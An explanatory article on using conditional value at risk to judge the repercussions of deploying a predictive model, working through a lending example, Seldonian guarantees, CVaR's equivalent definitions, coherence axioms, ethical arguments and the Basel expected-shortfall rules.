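# Conditional value at risk as a measure of the repercussions of deploying a model

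## Judging a new model from the records of an old one

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Banks use it to describe how much they lose when things go badly. It can also describe a predictive model's effects on people, by averaging over those who fare worst once the model is in use. An organisation that plans to replace one model with another would like to know this figure, or at least an upper limit on it, before making the change, but often its only evidence is records from the model already in use.

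Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether loan applicants will repay, and has now trained a second model that seems to predict better. Better predictions mean fewer bad loans, but the lender's decisions also affect applicants, who may end up with debts they cannot service or without money they could have put to good use. One cannot tell whether applicants will be better or worse off from a gain in accuracy, or from the usual fairness checks, which compare a model's predictions across groups. Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model can pass such checks and still damage the long-term welfare of the group that the checks should protect. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) started from that result in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. They used a bank as their running example and proposed measuring the effect of a decision by the applicant's savings rate two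 years later.

### The old model's records

The same five researchers, Weber, Metevier and colleagues, later extended the idea beyond fairness in *Beyond Prediction*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The paper defines a *repercussion* as any number, specific to one person or case, that someone can observe after a model's prediction has informed a decision. Smaller values are better. In the lender example, the repercussion is the fall in an applicant's savings rate over two years, in percentage points, so 5 is a bad outcome and −2 means that the savings rate rose. The 2022 version uses the savings rate itself, so larger values are better and the signs flip. A repercussion must be measurable, so an applicant's distress at a refusal doesn't count until the lender finds a way to put a number on it.

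Call the model in service the old model, β, and the candidate the new model, π. Each record from the old model's time has four entries:

- X, the features: age, monthly income, debt relative to income, number of open loans and the like.
- Y, the true label: here, whether the applicant fell more than 90 days behind on a payment.
- Ŷ, the prediction that the old model made.
- R(β), the repercussion that followed.

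The second entry is somewhat idealised in lending, because a lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The missing outcomes make any estimate of accuracy less reliable. They affect an estimate of repercussions less, because a refused applicant's savings rate can in principle be observed, though the lender would have to ask the applicant for it.

Both models are stochastic. Given an applicant's features x, the old model assigns a probability β(x, ŷ) to each possible prediction ŷ and then draws one. If it gives "will repay" a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten applicants with those features will receive that prediction. Weber and colleagues assume that whoever wants to replace the old model also trained it, and so knows these probabilities.

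The lender can test the new model's accuracy in the standard way, by running it on the features in held-out records, which were not used in training, and comparing its predictions with the true labels. This works because the label in a record does not depend on which model made the prediction (leaving aside the refused applicants). The same procedure fails for repercussions. Running the new model on an old applicant's features yields a new prediction, but the savings rate in her record is still the one that followed the old prediction. If the old model predicted default and the lender refused her, the record shows how she fared without the loan, but nobody observed how she would have fared with it.

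Suppose the two models' predictions agree for 900 of 1,000 held-out applicants and differ for 100. Dropping the 100 and averaging over the rest would leave out the people the switch affects. The remaining 900 are also not a representative sample of applicants, because models tend to agree on clear-cut cases.

Even the 900 are informative only if, as Weber and colleagues assume, the distribution of the repercussion for a given person and a given prediction is the same whichever model made the prediction. For example, whether a neural network or a random forest judged an applicant creditworthy should not affect her savings. That seems right as long as the lender acts on the predictions as it did before. If it introduces the new model together with larger loans or a different interest rate, the assumption fails because the old records come from a different policy.

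One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to simulate the switch with a mathematical model of how loans affect savings. Much earlier work, including that of Liu and colleagues, assumes that such a model is known. For a real population it rarely is, because many social and economic factors affect a household's finances. The alternative is *off-policy evaluation*, a family of methods that use data collected under one decision rule to estimate what another would have caused. These methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions. Weber and colleagues use one that gives more weight to the old records whose predictions the new model would be more likely to make.

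### The constraint and the guarantee

An estimate alone does not tell the lender whether to deploy. It also needs a standard, which it can express as a function g of the model:

g(π) = (measure of the repercussion under π) − τ

The threshold τ is the largest value that the lender will accept, in the units of the repercussion itself, and a model is acceptable when g(π) ≤ 0. Weber and colleagues take the average as their measure, restricted if need be to some group of people, so that their constraint reads g(π) = E[R(π) | c(X, Y)] − τ. Here E stands for the expected value and c(X, Y) is a condition such as "the applicant is under 30". The threshold can be a figure fixed in advance. It can also be the group's average in the old records: if savings rates among the under-30s fell by 3 points on average under the old model, then τ = 3 requires the new one to do no worse. (Strictly, no worse than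 that recorded figure. The old model's true average may be a little different, and the guarantee below treats τ as a fixed number.)

The lender never learns g(π) exactly, because it has a finite number of records and another two years' worth would have come out differently. What it can have is an algorithm that seldom errs. Write D for the data and a(D) for the model that the algorithm a returns when it receives them. The requirement is

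Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability that the user is willing to tolerate, 0.05 for instance. The only random thing in this expression is D. Imagine 1,000 lenders in identical circumstances, each with its own independently collected records and each running the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them would end up with an unacceptable model. The statement is about the algorithm, and it does not translate into a 95 per cent chance that the particular model on the lender's desk is fine. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, are careful about this: a given model either meets the standard or it doesn't, and no amount of data makes that a matter of chance.

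When the records are too few, or no model could meet the standard, the algorithm may return *No Solution Found* instead of a model. By convention g equals 0 for that answer, so it never counts as a failure. An algorithm could therefore satisfy the guarantee uselessly by returning No Solution Found every time. For this reason, Weber and colleagues also prove that their algorithm, THEIA, will return an acceptable model with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, provided that such a model exists and some technical conditions hold. Abstaining is only practical where there is something to fall back on. The lender can fall back on its old model, but if it set τ below what the old model achieves, that model does not meet the standard either.

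An algorithm can guarantee this without knowing g. Suppose it picks a candidate, uses fresh records to compute an upper bound U on the candidate's g, and returns the candidate only if U ≤ 0. If it returns an unacceptable model, then g > 0 ≥ U, so the bound has failed. If the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an unacceptable model with probability at most δ. This argument does not require the measure inside g to be an average.

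Algorithms with this guarantee are called *Seldonian*, and the idea predates its application to repercussions. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues presented it in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in Science in 2019, following a 2017 preprint. The algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In the preprint, they explain that Seldon lives in a universe where Asimov's laws of robotics, which do not allow for probabilities, had failed to control machines adequately, and that the problem he solved would probably have needed probabilistic constraints. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, absolute certainty is impossible because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

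In ordinary machine learning, a user who wants to prevent some harm adds a penalty for it to the quantity that the algorithm optimises, and has to guess how heavy the penalty should be. Thomas and colleagues wanted the user to state only the harm and the tolerable probability of failure, and to leave the rest to the algorithm's designer. In one experiment, they simulated the adjustment of insulin doses for type 1 diabetes and compared a Seldonian algorithm with a conventional one that penalised low blood sugar. Despite the penalty, the conventional algorithm often proposed treatment policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, while the Seldonian one never did in 200 trials. The evidence comes from a simulator, and the researchers offer it as proof of principle, but it is a fair demonstration that penalising a harm in the objective does not remove the need to test the result for it.

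Some of these guarantees are approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms *quasi-Seldonian* if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, typically that an average of many observations is exactly normally distributed. Weber and colleagues used a bound of this kind, based on Student's t-test, in their experiments.

### From the average to the worst cases

The insulin constraint applied to an expected value, as did the constraints in the two experiments by Weber and colleagues, one on young people leaving foster care and one on loan applicants. In both experiments, the new model's average repercussion in each group had to stay at or below the old model's. But an average can stay the same while a minority of applicants fare much worse, if the others gain enough to offset their losses. A lender worried about ruined borrowers would want to constrain the worst outcomes instead.

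In an appendix, Weber and colleagues suggest that CVaR might suit risk-sensitive applications, and the median applications with noisy data. For the necessary bounds they cite *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021), which estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under a new decision rule from data collected under old ones, and uses it to derive high-confidence bounds on CVaR and many other quantities. Weber and colleagues write that the two methods can be combined, but they report no experiment that does so. Their main text says that the appendix shows how to enforce constraints of this kind, which overstates what the appendix provides, a single paragraph with a reference.

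Still, the suggestion is sound in principle, because the guarantee requires only a valid upper bound on g, and Chandak and colleagues supply one for CVaR. The suggestion would also fix a weakness that Thomas and colleagues pointed out in 2017, which is that methods that optimise CVaR directly typically lack practical guarantees about the solutions they return. The argument does not establish how many records a lender would need for the bound to be tight enough to use.

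Working with the worst cases takes a little more vocabulary than working with averages. The *distribution function* F gives, for each value v, the probability that the repercussion is at most v:

F(v) = Pr(R ≤ v)

The *quantile* at level p is the smallest value v for which F(v) ≥ p. Suppose that under the new model, out of every 1,000 applicants, 600 would see no change in their savings rate, 280 would see it fall by 2 points, 70 by 10 points and 50 by 30 points. Then F(0) = 0.60, F(2) = 0.88, F(10) = 0.95 and F(30) = 1. The quantile at level 0.9 is 10, because F(2) is below 0.9 and F(10) is above it.

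The *tail level* α is the share of worst cases over which CVaR averages. In the example, α = 0.1 gives the worst 100 applicants, who are the 50 whose savings rate fell by 30 points and 50 of the 70 whose rate fell by 10. The smallest repercussion in this group, 10 points, is the *value at risk* (VaR), the quantile at level 1 − α. The group's average, 20 points, is the CVaR. The average over all 1,000 applicants is only 2.76 points, so a lender that capped the overall average at 3 points would accept this model (g = 2.76 − 3 = −0.24), while one that capped the CVaR at 15 points would reject it (g = 20 − 15 = 5).

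(Chandak and colleagues work with rewards, where the worst outcomes are the smallest, so their CVaR averages over the lower end of the distribution.)

The tail level α and the failure probability δ are easy to confuse, because both are small numbers that a user picks and both concern things going wrong. The tail level is part of the definition of the CVaR. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.05 leaves only the 50 worst-hit applicants in the average and raises the CVaR from 20 to 30 points, and it would do so even if the lender knew the distribution perfectly. The failure probability is needed only because the lender has to infer the distribution from records. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.05 doesn't change the CVaR but raises the upper bound on it, so the lender needs more records before it can approve the same model. Weber and colleagues call δ a "confidence level", although a smaller δ means more confidence,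 and in one of their experiments they use α for how strongly predictions influence repercussions.

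## What conditional value at risk measures

Two imaginary models, simpler than the lender's, show how CVaR works. Under Model A, every person loses 1 unit. Under Model B, 95 per cent of people lose nothing and the other 5 per cent lose 20 units each. The unit could be a percentage point of the savings rate or anything else the lender can measure. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, both models have an average repercussion of 1, and a limit on the average would either allow both or rule out both.

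Take α = 0.1, so that the VaR is the quantile at level 0.9. Under model A, F jumps from 0 to 1 at v = 1, so the VaR is 1. Under model B, F(0) is 0.95, which is above 0.9, so the VaR is 0. A lender who went by VaR would prefer model B, and would still prefer it if the unlucky 5 per cent lost 200 units each instead of 20. In *Expected Shortfall* (2001), Acerbi and Tasche trace the problem to VaR being the *minimum* loss among the worst α share of cases. They write that no question was asked more often in financial risk management at the time than how large this minimum is. They proposed using the average loss among those cases instead, which is the CVaR.

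Under model A, the worst-off 100 of the 1,000 people lose 1 unit each, so the CVaR is 1. Under model B, only 50 people lose anything, so the worst-off 100 are those 50 plus any 50 of the 950 who lose nothing. Their average loss is (50 × 20 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 10, so the CVaR is 10.

The general formula follows the same two steps. It adds up the repercussions above the VaR and then tops up the group with cases exactly at the VaR until it amounts to a share α of the population:

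CVaR = (1/α) × { E[R · 1(R > VaR)] + VaR × (α − Pr(R > VaR)) }

Here 1(R > VaR) equals 1 for people whose repercussion exceeds the VaR and 0 for everyone else. For model B the formula gives (1/0.1) × {0.05 × 20 + 0 × (0.1 − 0.05)} = 10.

### When many cases share one value

CVaR is often described as the mean loss beyond VaR, which is correct for a repercussion that varies smoothly, so that no single value has a positive probability. For model B, this description is ambiguous, and it is wrong under either reading because neither averages over a tenth of the people. If "beyond" means strictly above the VaR, the lender averages over the 50 people who lost 20 units and gets 20. If it means at or above the VaR, the lender averages over the whole population and gets 1.

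Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call these two figures the upper and the lower CVaR, and show that the true CVaR lies between them or equals one of them. They also show that the true CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the upper CVaR. The weight on the VaR is the fraction of the worst α share that the top-up supplies. For model B at α = 0.1, the top-up supplies half of that share, so the CVaR is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.

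Here are the four quantities for model B at several tail levels:

| Tail level α | VaR | Mean strictly above VaR | Mean at or above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 20 | no such cases | 20 | 20 |

Only the last column responds sensibly to α. The mean strictly above VaR is 20 whether the lender asks about the worst half or the worst twentieth. The VaR and the mean at or above it stay the same until α drops below 0.05, then jump to 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev call such instability "distressing" in a measure that governs large sums of money. It is no better in one that governs deployment, since nobody has a principled reason to choose 0.05 over 0.049.

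Shared values are likely to be common in repercussions, because many decisions have no effect on most people. They are also unavoidable in data. A file of 1,000 records is itself a distribution in which each recorded value has a probability of at least one in a thousand, so its distribution function rises in steps.

The instability of VaR also affects estimation. Suppose the lender takes α = 0.05 and has 1,000 records from model B. About 50 of them will show a loss of 20 units, but the count varies by chance, typically by 7 or so in either direction. With 57 such records the fiftieth-worst loss is 20, and with 43 it is 0. More records don't help, because the proportion showing a loss keeps crossing 5 per cent, so the estimated VaR keeps switching between 0 and 20. The average over the worst 50 records is 20 in the first case and 17.2 in the second. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence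 of Expected Shortfall*, prove that this average converges to the true CVaR as the number of records grows, whether or not records share the same loss, provided that the losses have a finite mean.

### Three equivalent forms

CVaR has several definitions that look unrelated but always give the same number. Three are useful for judging models because each makes a different property easy to see.

**An average of quantiles.** Line people up from the least to the most affected, and let q(p) be the repercussion of the person who stands a fraction p of the way along, which is the quantile at level p. Then

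CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ q(p) dp, with p running from 1 − α to 1

Under model B, q(p) is 0 for p between 0.9 and 0.95 and 20 for p between 0.95 and 1. The area under the curve is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives 10. Shared values cause no difficulty, because the lender cuts the line at exactly 0.9 even if the people on both sides of the cut are identical. CVaR also doesn't jump when α changes, because moving the cut a little adds or removes only a thin slice of the area. Acerbi and Tasche regard this form as the most fundamental way to write CVaR.

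**A minimum.** Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced a different formula in 2000, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

CVaR = the minimum over all numbers t of { t + E[max(R − t, 0)] / α }

The formula gives the CVaR without containing a quantile because the t that minimizes it is the VaR. Here t is a level of harm that the lender counts once for everybody, and harm above that level counts 1/α times, or ten times when α = 0.1. Raising t by one small unit adds one unit to the first term and lowers the second by Pr(R > t)/α units, because everyone above t now has one unit less of excess. Raising t therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a share α of people are above it, and stops doing so once the share has fallen to α or below, which happens at the VaR. The expression then equals the VaR plus the total excess above it, spread over a share α of the population, which is the CVaR.

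For model B at α = 0.1, a few values of t show the pattern:

- t = −1 gives −1 + (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21) / 0.1 = 19
- t = 0 gives 0 + (0.05 × 20) / 0.1 = 10
- t = 5 gives 5 + (0.05 × 15) / 0.1 = 12.5
- t = 20 gives 20 + 0 = 20

The minimum is 10, at t = 0, so the same calculation gives both the CVaR (10) and the VaR (0). The original proof covered only distributions without shared values, and the 2002 article removed that restriction. Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted the formula for choosing portfolios. An investor can search over portfolios and t together, without first working out each portfolio's VaR. If the loss is a convex function of the decision (roughly, bowl-shaped), the joint search is also a convex problem, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a false minimum. A wrong choice of t can only make the expression too large, so the formula can also be used to construct upper bounds.

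**A reweighted mean.** Suppose someone wants to make a model look as bad as possible by counting some people more heavily than others. Every person starts with a weight of 1. The critic may change the weights, but the average weight must stay at 1, no weight may be negative and none may exceed 1/α. The largest mean that the critic can reach is the CVaR:

CVaR = the maximum of E[W · R] over all weights W with 0 ≤ W ≤ 1/α and E[W] = 1

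With α = 0.1, the cap on each person's weight is 10. For 1,000 people under model B, the critic gives a weight of 10 to each of the 50 who lost 20 units. That uses 500 of the 1,000 units of weight, and the other 500 have to go to people who lost nothing. The reweighted mean is 50 × 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 10. Under model A, everyone loses 1 unit, so the reweighted mean is 1 whatever weights the critic chooses.

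The critic gets the highest mean by assigning weight to the worst cases first, up to the cap on each. Under any other set of weights, somebody badly affected has a weight below the cap while somebody less affected has a positive weight. Shifting weight from the second person to the first raises the mean, and the critic can keep doing this until the worst α share of cases carries all the weight. Acerbi and Tasche use weights of this kind in their proofs, with a fractional weight for cases exactly at the VaR.

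In the reweighted form, averaging over one group means giving each member a weight of one divided by the group's share of the population, and everyone else a weight of zero. If the group's share is at least α, those weights respect the cap, so the group's average repercussion can't exceed the CVaR. Under model B, no group that contains at least a tenth of the population has an average loss above 10 units, even if nobody thought of that group beforehand. The same reasoning gives some protection if the mix of people changes after deployment.

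### What the tail level changes

As α rises towards 1, the cap on the weights falls towards 1. When α is 1, everyone has a weight of 1, because the weights must average 1 and none may exceed it, and the CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α falls towards 0, the cap rises without limit, so the critic can put all the weight on the worst-off person or on a few people nearly as badly off, and the CVaR approaches the worst possible case.

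For model A the CVaR is 1 at every tail level. For model B it is 1/α when α is at least 0.05 and 20 when α is smaller, so the two models tie only at α = 1. Model B's CVaR reaches the worst-case value of 20 at α = 0.05. Whenever the worst value has a positive probability, the CVaR equals that value once α is no larger than the probability, because the tail then contains only worst cases. If a repercussion has no upper limit, its CVaR can grow without limit as α shrinks. In either case the CVaR never falls when α is lowered, and it is never smaller than the mean or the VaR.

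Rockafellar and Uryasev show how to limit CVaR at several tail levels at once, which they call shaping the risk. For example, a lender could require an average of at most 1.5 units, a CVaR of at most 8 at α = 0.1 and a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.01. Model B would meet the limits on the average and on the worst hundredth but fail the one on the worst tenth.

### Coherence

Much of the financial case for CVaR rests on a set of axioms. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has all of them. Let ρ be the measure, R and S two uncertain costs, c a fixed number and k a positive one. In terms of costs, the axioms are:

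- *Monotonicity*: if R is at most S in every case, then ρ(R) ≤ ρ(S).
- *Translation invariance*: ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) + c.
- *Positive homogeneity*: ρ(kR) = k ρ(R).
- *Subadditivity*: ρ(R + S) ≤ ρ(R) + ρ(S).

VaR satisfies all of them except subadditivity. Suppose the lender uses one model to decide on loans and another to set credit-card limits, and every customer passes through both. Each model has the same pattern of losses as model B. The loan model makes 5 per cent of customers lose 20 units each, and the card model does the same to a different 5 per cent. Let α be 0.08. Each model alone harms less than 8 per cent of customers, so its VaR is 0. Together they make 10 per cent of customers lose 20 units each, so the combined VaR is 20, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs.

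(At α = 0.1 the example would not work, because exactly 10 per cent of customers lose something and the VaR of the total is still 0.)

Acerbi and Tasche use the same construction with two risky bonds that never default together, and remark that it is less academic than it looks. They also show that the mean at or above VaR breaks the axiom. In the lender's case, that mean is 1 for each model but 20 for the total, which is above the sum of 2. CVaR satisfies the axiom here. It is 0.05 × 20 / 0.08 = 12.5 for each model and 20 for the total, which is below the sum of 25.

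Suppose instead that both models harm the same 5 per cent of customers, who each lose 40 units in total. The CVaR of the total rises to 0.05 × 40 / 0.08 = 25, the sum of the two models' separate CVaRs, while the VaR of the total drops back to 0. A decision based on VaR would therefore favour concentrating both losses on the same people over spreading them.

The proof that CVaR is always subadditive takes only a few lines. Acerbi and Tasche give it for a finite sample. Out of n customers, take the worst-off αn by *total* loss (assume that αn is a whole number). Their average total loss is the sum of two averages over the same people, one for the loan losses and one for the card losses. The average loan loss in this group can't exceed the average over the αn customers with the largest loan losses, since those are the largest there are. The same holds for the card losses. Hence

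CVaR(R + S) ≤ CVaR(R) + CVaR(S)

with equality when the same customers are worst off in both respects. For distributions in general, the longer proof in the 2002 paper replaces the group of αn customers with the capped weights of the reweighted form. The argument depends on averaging over the same number of people each time, and for this reason it doesn't carry over to the mean at or above VaR. In the example, that mean covers all customers for each model alone and only 10 per cent of them for the total.

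### Sums of money and harms to people

Acerbi and Tasche hold that the axioms define what a risk measure is, so they do not count VaR as one. They compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules on market risk. But the axioms come from a setting in which one owner adds up gains and losses, and they are not all equally important when the losses belong to different people.

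Monotonicity requires that a measure never rate a new model as more harmful than the old one if the new model leaves nobody worse off. A measure without this property is no use for deciding whether to deploy. The mean plus twice the standard deviation, a common yardstick, lacks it. A model that causes half the people no loss and the other half a loss of 1 unit scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while Model A, which causes everyone a loss of 1 unit, scores only 1.

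For a bank, ρ is the capital it must hold, and translation invariance means that an extra million in cash lowers the requirement by a million. This interpretation doesn't carry over to a lender's applicants, because nobody holds capital against an applicant's shrinking savings, but the axiom is still useful for comparing models. If a recession takes 2 points off everyone's savings rate whichever model the lender uses, the CVaR of each model rises by 2 points and their order stays the same.

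Positive homogeneity mainly concerns units. If the repercussion and the threshold τ change by the same factor, as when the lender measures savings in hundredths of a point instead of percentage points, the decision must stay the same. A stronger reading implies that doubling everyone's loss makes things exactly twice as bad. That is open to doubt, because losing 40 points of one's savings rate could be far more than twice as bad as losing 20. If so, the remedy is to put the repercussion on a scale that reflects how bad the losses are before computing CVaR.

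Subadditivity is the axiom most clearly suited to portfolios. Acerbi and Tasche defend it with the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risks. If the risk measure is subadditive, the regulator can conclude that the bank as a whole has enough capital. A gain in one branch can offset a loss in another, whereas an applicant who loses 20 units gets nothing from her neighbour's gain.

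More importantly, pooling two groups of people is different from adding two losses. Suppose a lender has 500 customers in one town and 500 in another. In the first town its model has the effects of model B, so 25 customers lose 20 units and 475 lose nothing. In the second town every customer loses 10 units. At α = 0.1 the CVaR is 10 in both towns. Among all 1,000 customers, the worst 100 are the 25 who lost 20 units and 75 people from the second town, so the CVaR is (25 × 20 + 75 × 10) / 100 = 12.5. The pooled CVaR is higher than either town's, which can't happen with an average.

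This doesn't contradict subadditivity, because pooling the towns doesn't add one customer's loss to another's. The first town's worst tenth included 25 people who had lost nothing, and people from the second town replace them in the pooled worst tenth. A lender therefore can't confirm that the CVaR of all its customers is within a limit by checking that each branch's is. It has to compute the CVaR for all of them together.

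Subadditivity is still useful when several harms fall on the same people, as with the loan and the credit card. If the CVaR is at most 12.5 units for each decision, the lender knows that the CVaR of the total is at most 25, even without knowing how the two losses overlap. The axiom also helps with optimisation, because together with positive homogeneity it implies convexity. This advantage is smaller for predictive models than for portfolios. A portfolio's loss is the sum of the losses on its holdings, whereas the effect of a neural network on people's savings is rarely a convex function of its parameters.

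When the quantity is harm to people, a better reason to avoid VaR than its incoherence is that, at α = 0.1, VaR can be 0 no matter how much harm one person in twenty suffers.

### Conventions and names

Formulas from different sources usually differ in signs, levels or names. Financial papers often start from profits instead of costs. Some writers use α for the fraction of cases in the tail and others for the fraction outside it, so α = 0.05 in one paper and α = 0.95 in another can refer to the same 5% of cases. The table converts the most common variants into costs with a tail level α.

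| What the source uses | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Profits or rewards X, where larger is better | Set R = −X |
| Expected shortfall of a profit X, as in Acerbi and Tasche | Leave it as it is: the definition already contains the minus sign |
| CVaR as the average of the lowest rewards, as in Chandak and colleagues | Change the sign; a lower bound on it becomes an upper bound on the CVaR of costs |
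| "95% CVaR", or α = 0.95 as a confidence level, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev | Read it as a tail level of 0.05, and replace 1 − α in the formulas with α |
| "Expected shortfall", "average value at risk", "superquantile" | Usually the same as CVaR |
| "Tail VaR", "tail conditional expectation", "mean shortfall" | Check the definition: it may be the mean beyond VaR, which differs from CVaR when cases share a value |

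Rockafellar and Uryasev changed their own usage. The abstract of their first paper gives mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for CVaR. Their 2002 article gives the three names to different quantities. Mean shortfall is the mean of the losses strictly above VaR, mean excess loss is that mean minus VaR, and tail VaR is the mean of the losses at or above VaR. For model B at α = 0.1, mean shortfall and mean excess loss are both 20, tail VaR is 1, and CVaR is 10.

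In a phrase such as "95% upper bound on the 90% CVaR", the first percentage corresponds to δ = 0.05 and the second to α = 0.1.

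## Why look at the worst outcomes instead of the average

A lender could know exactly how two models would affect its applicants and still be unsure which to deploy, because the average and the CVaR can favour different models. Choosing which measure to follow is partly a moral question and partly a question about what the recorded numbers mean.

### Gains to many, harm to a few

Suppose a new model lowers the savings rate of 5 per cent of applicants by 20 points and raises everyone else's by 1.1 points. The average repercussion is 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1.1 = −0.045, a slight improvement, so a lender that constrains only the average may deploy the model. This would severely harm one applicant in twenty in exchange for gains the others may not notice. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is (0.05 × 20 − 0.05 × 1.1) / 0.1 = 9.45 points.

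The arithmetic counts against using the average only if we also assume that other people's gains do not make up for an applicant's loss. Someone who saves less this year to save more next year bears the loss and gets the benefit, but here the applicant bears the loss and other people get the benefit. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses across a population treats many people as if they were one.

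Economists sometimes reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the example they just about could, since for every 1,000 applicants the gains come to 1,045 points and the losses to 1,000. But if nobody makes the payments, the possibility is no comfort to the applicants who lost 20 points. (If somebody does make them, they should show up in the savings rates that the lender records, and the CVaR falls.)

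Some harms are also irreversible. An applicant who loses her home because of a loan she could not afford doesn't get it back when the lender corrects its model. This is a good reason to test a model before deployment instead of learning from its mistakes. Irreversibility supports using CVaR only if the irreversible harms are also the largest recorded ones. CVaR selects the worst tenth by the size of the loss, so it may include temporary losses, such as a savings rate that dips for two years and recovers in the third.

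These premises imply that severe harms should count for more than they do in an average, but not that CVaR is the right way to count them. CVaR is an average over the worst α share, so within that share one person's gain still offsets another's loss. Anyone who rejected all such trade-offs would have to go by the single worst outcome. Severe harms can also be given more weight by putting losses on a steeper scale before averaging them over everybody. A steeper scale gives a loss more weight because it is large, whereas CVaR does so because it is larger than most other people's. Much of the disagreement about CVaR is over which of these reasons should determine the weight.

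### A patient who has the operation once

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) motivates CVaR with the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. She will have the operation only once or twice in her life, so she may care more about the range of results from one operation than about the average over hundreds. That is a fair reason to look beyond the average, but it doesn't explain why we should look at the worst tenth or quarter in particular. The patient is also taking the risk for herself. A hospital that chooses a procedure for 10,000 patients gets something close to the average result, as does a lender with 10,000 applicants. The example applies to their decisions only if they should choose as the patient or the applicant would.

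Keramati and colleagues built an algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions have the best CVaR. When it has tried an action only a few times, it provisionally treats the action's results as better than those it has seen, which leads it to try the action again. They tested it in three simulators, using α = 0.25 in all their experiments.

In the simplest example, an operator decides at each of 25 stages whether to replace an ageing machine. At the last stage, replacing it costs about 10 on average and the cost varies little, while keeping it costs 8 on average but the cost varies a lot. An operator who goes by the mean keeps the machine. If the stated spread of 10 for the cost of keeping it is a standard deviation, the average cost over the worst quarter of cases is roughly 21 for keeping and under 11 for replacing, so an operator who goes by CVaR replaces it. The algorithm soon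 reached the best possible CVaR.

The second simulator modeled HIV treatment, with a choice among four drug regimens every 20 days for 1,000 days. It originally had no randomness, so optimizing the mean or the CVaR would have led to the same treatment. Keramati and colleagues added noise to each drug's effect so that the two goals would lead to different treatments. Their algorithm outperformed two others that also optimized CVaR but explored by sometimes choosing actions at random.

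The third experiment simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The researchers tuned the algorithms on one virtual patient and tested them on three others, measuring the share of training episodes in which blood sugar became dangerously low or high. With the new algorithm, the share fell from 11.2 to 4.2 per cent for one patient, from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent for another and from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent for the third.

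These figures don't show that optimising CVaR protects patients better than optimising the mean, because both algorithms in the comparison optimised CVaR and differed only in how they explored. Keramati and colleagues left out algorithms that maximise the mean because they have a different objective, which is reasonable in a study of how fast an algorithm learns. The machine example does compare the two objectives, but its designers chose costs that would make the two lead to different decisions. The experiments therefore show that an algorithm can learn efficiently to improve the worst quarter of outcomes, but whether it should do so has to be settled by argument.

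### The precedent in banking

Bank regulators have faced a similar choice between VaR and CVaR. The older international rules tied the capital a bank holds against trading losses to its 99% VaR, the loss it should exceed only 1% of the time. In 2016 the Basel Committee switched to expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, as part of a reform called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The current text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, sets the level at 97.5%, or α = 0.025.

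For normally distributed losses, switching from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall makes almost no difference, since the first is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the second is 2.34. The two measures can differ greatly when rare losses are very large. For example, a trading position that loses 100 million with a probability of 0.9%, and otherwise loses nothing, has a 99% VaR of zero but a 97.5% expected shortfall of 0.009 × 100 / 0.025 = 36 million.

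Ten years on, the reform is only partly in force. By the Basel Committee's count, the revised market-risk standards were in effect in about 40 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan already apply them, and the European Union, after two postponements, will apply them from January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029. The relief still had to pass up to six months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* explained in June. The United Kingdom plans to start with the standardised approach in 2027 and allow internal models from 2028. American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026, without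 a starting date.

Even where the standards apply, few banks calculate expected shortfall to meet them. Only trading desks that use a bank's internal models have to, whereas the standardised approach uses risk weights set by the regulator. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach. India's new rules require a simplified version of it from April 2027 (Maheshwari & Co., *RBI Issues Directions On Minimum Capital Requirements For Market Risk*, 2026). The European Commission refers to "very limited adoption worldwide" of internal models, and risk managers told Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, that they expected the planned reforms to increase adoption only slightly.

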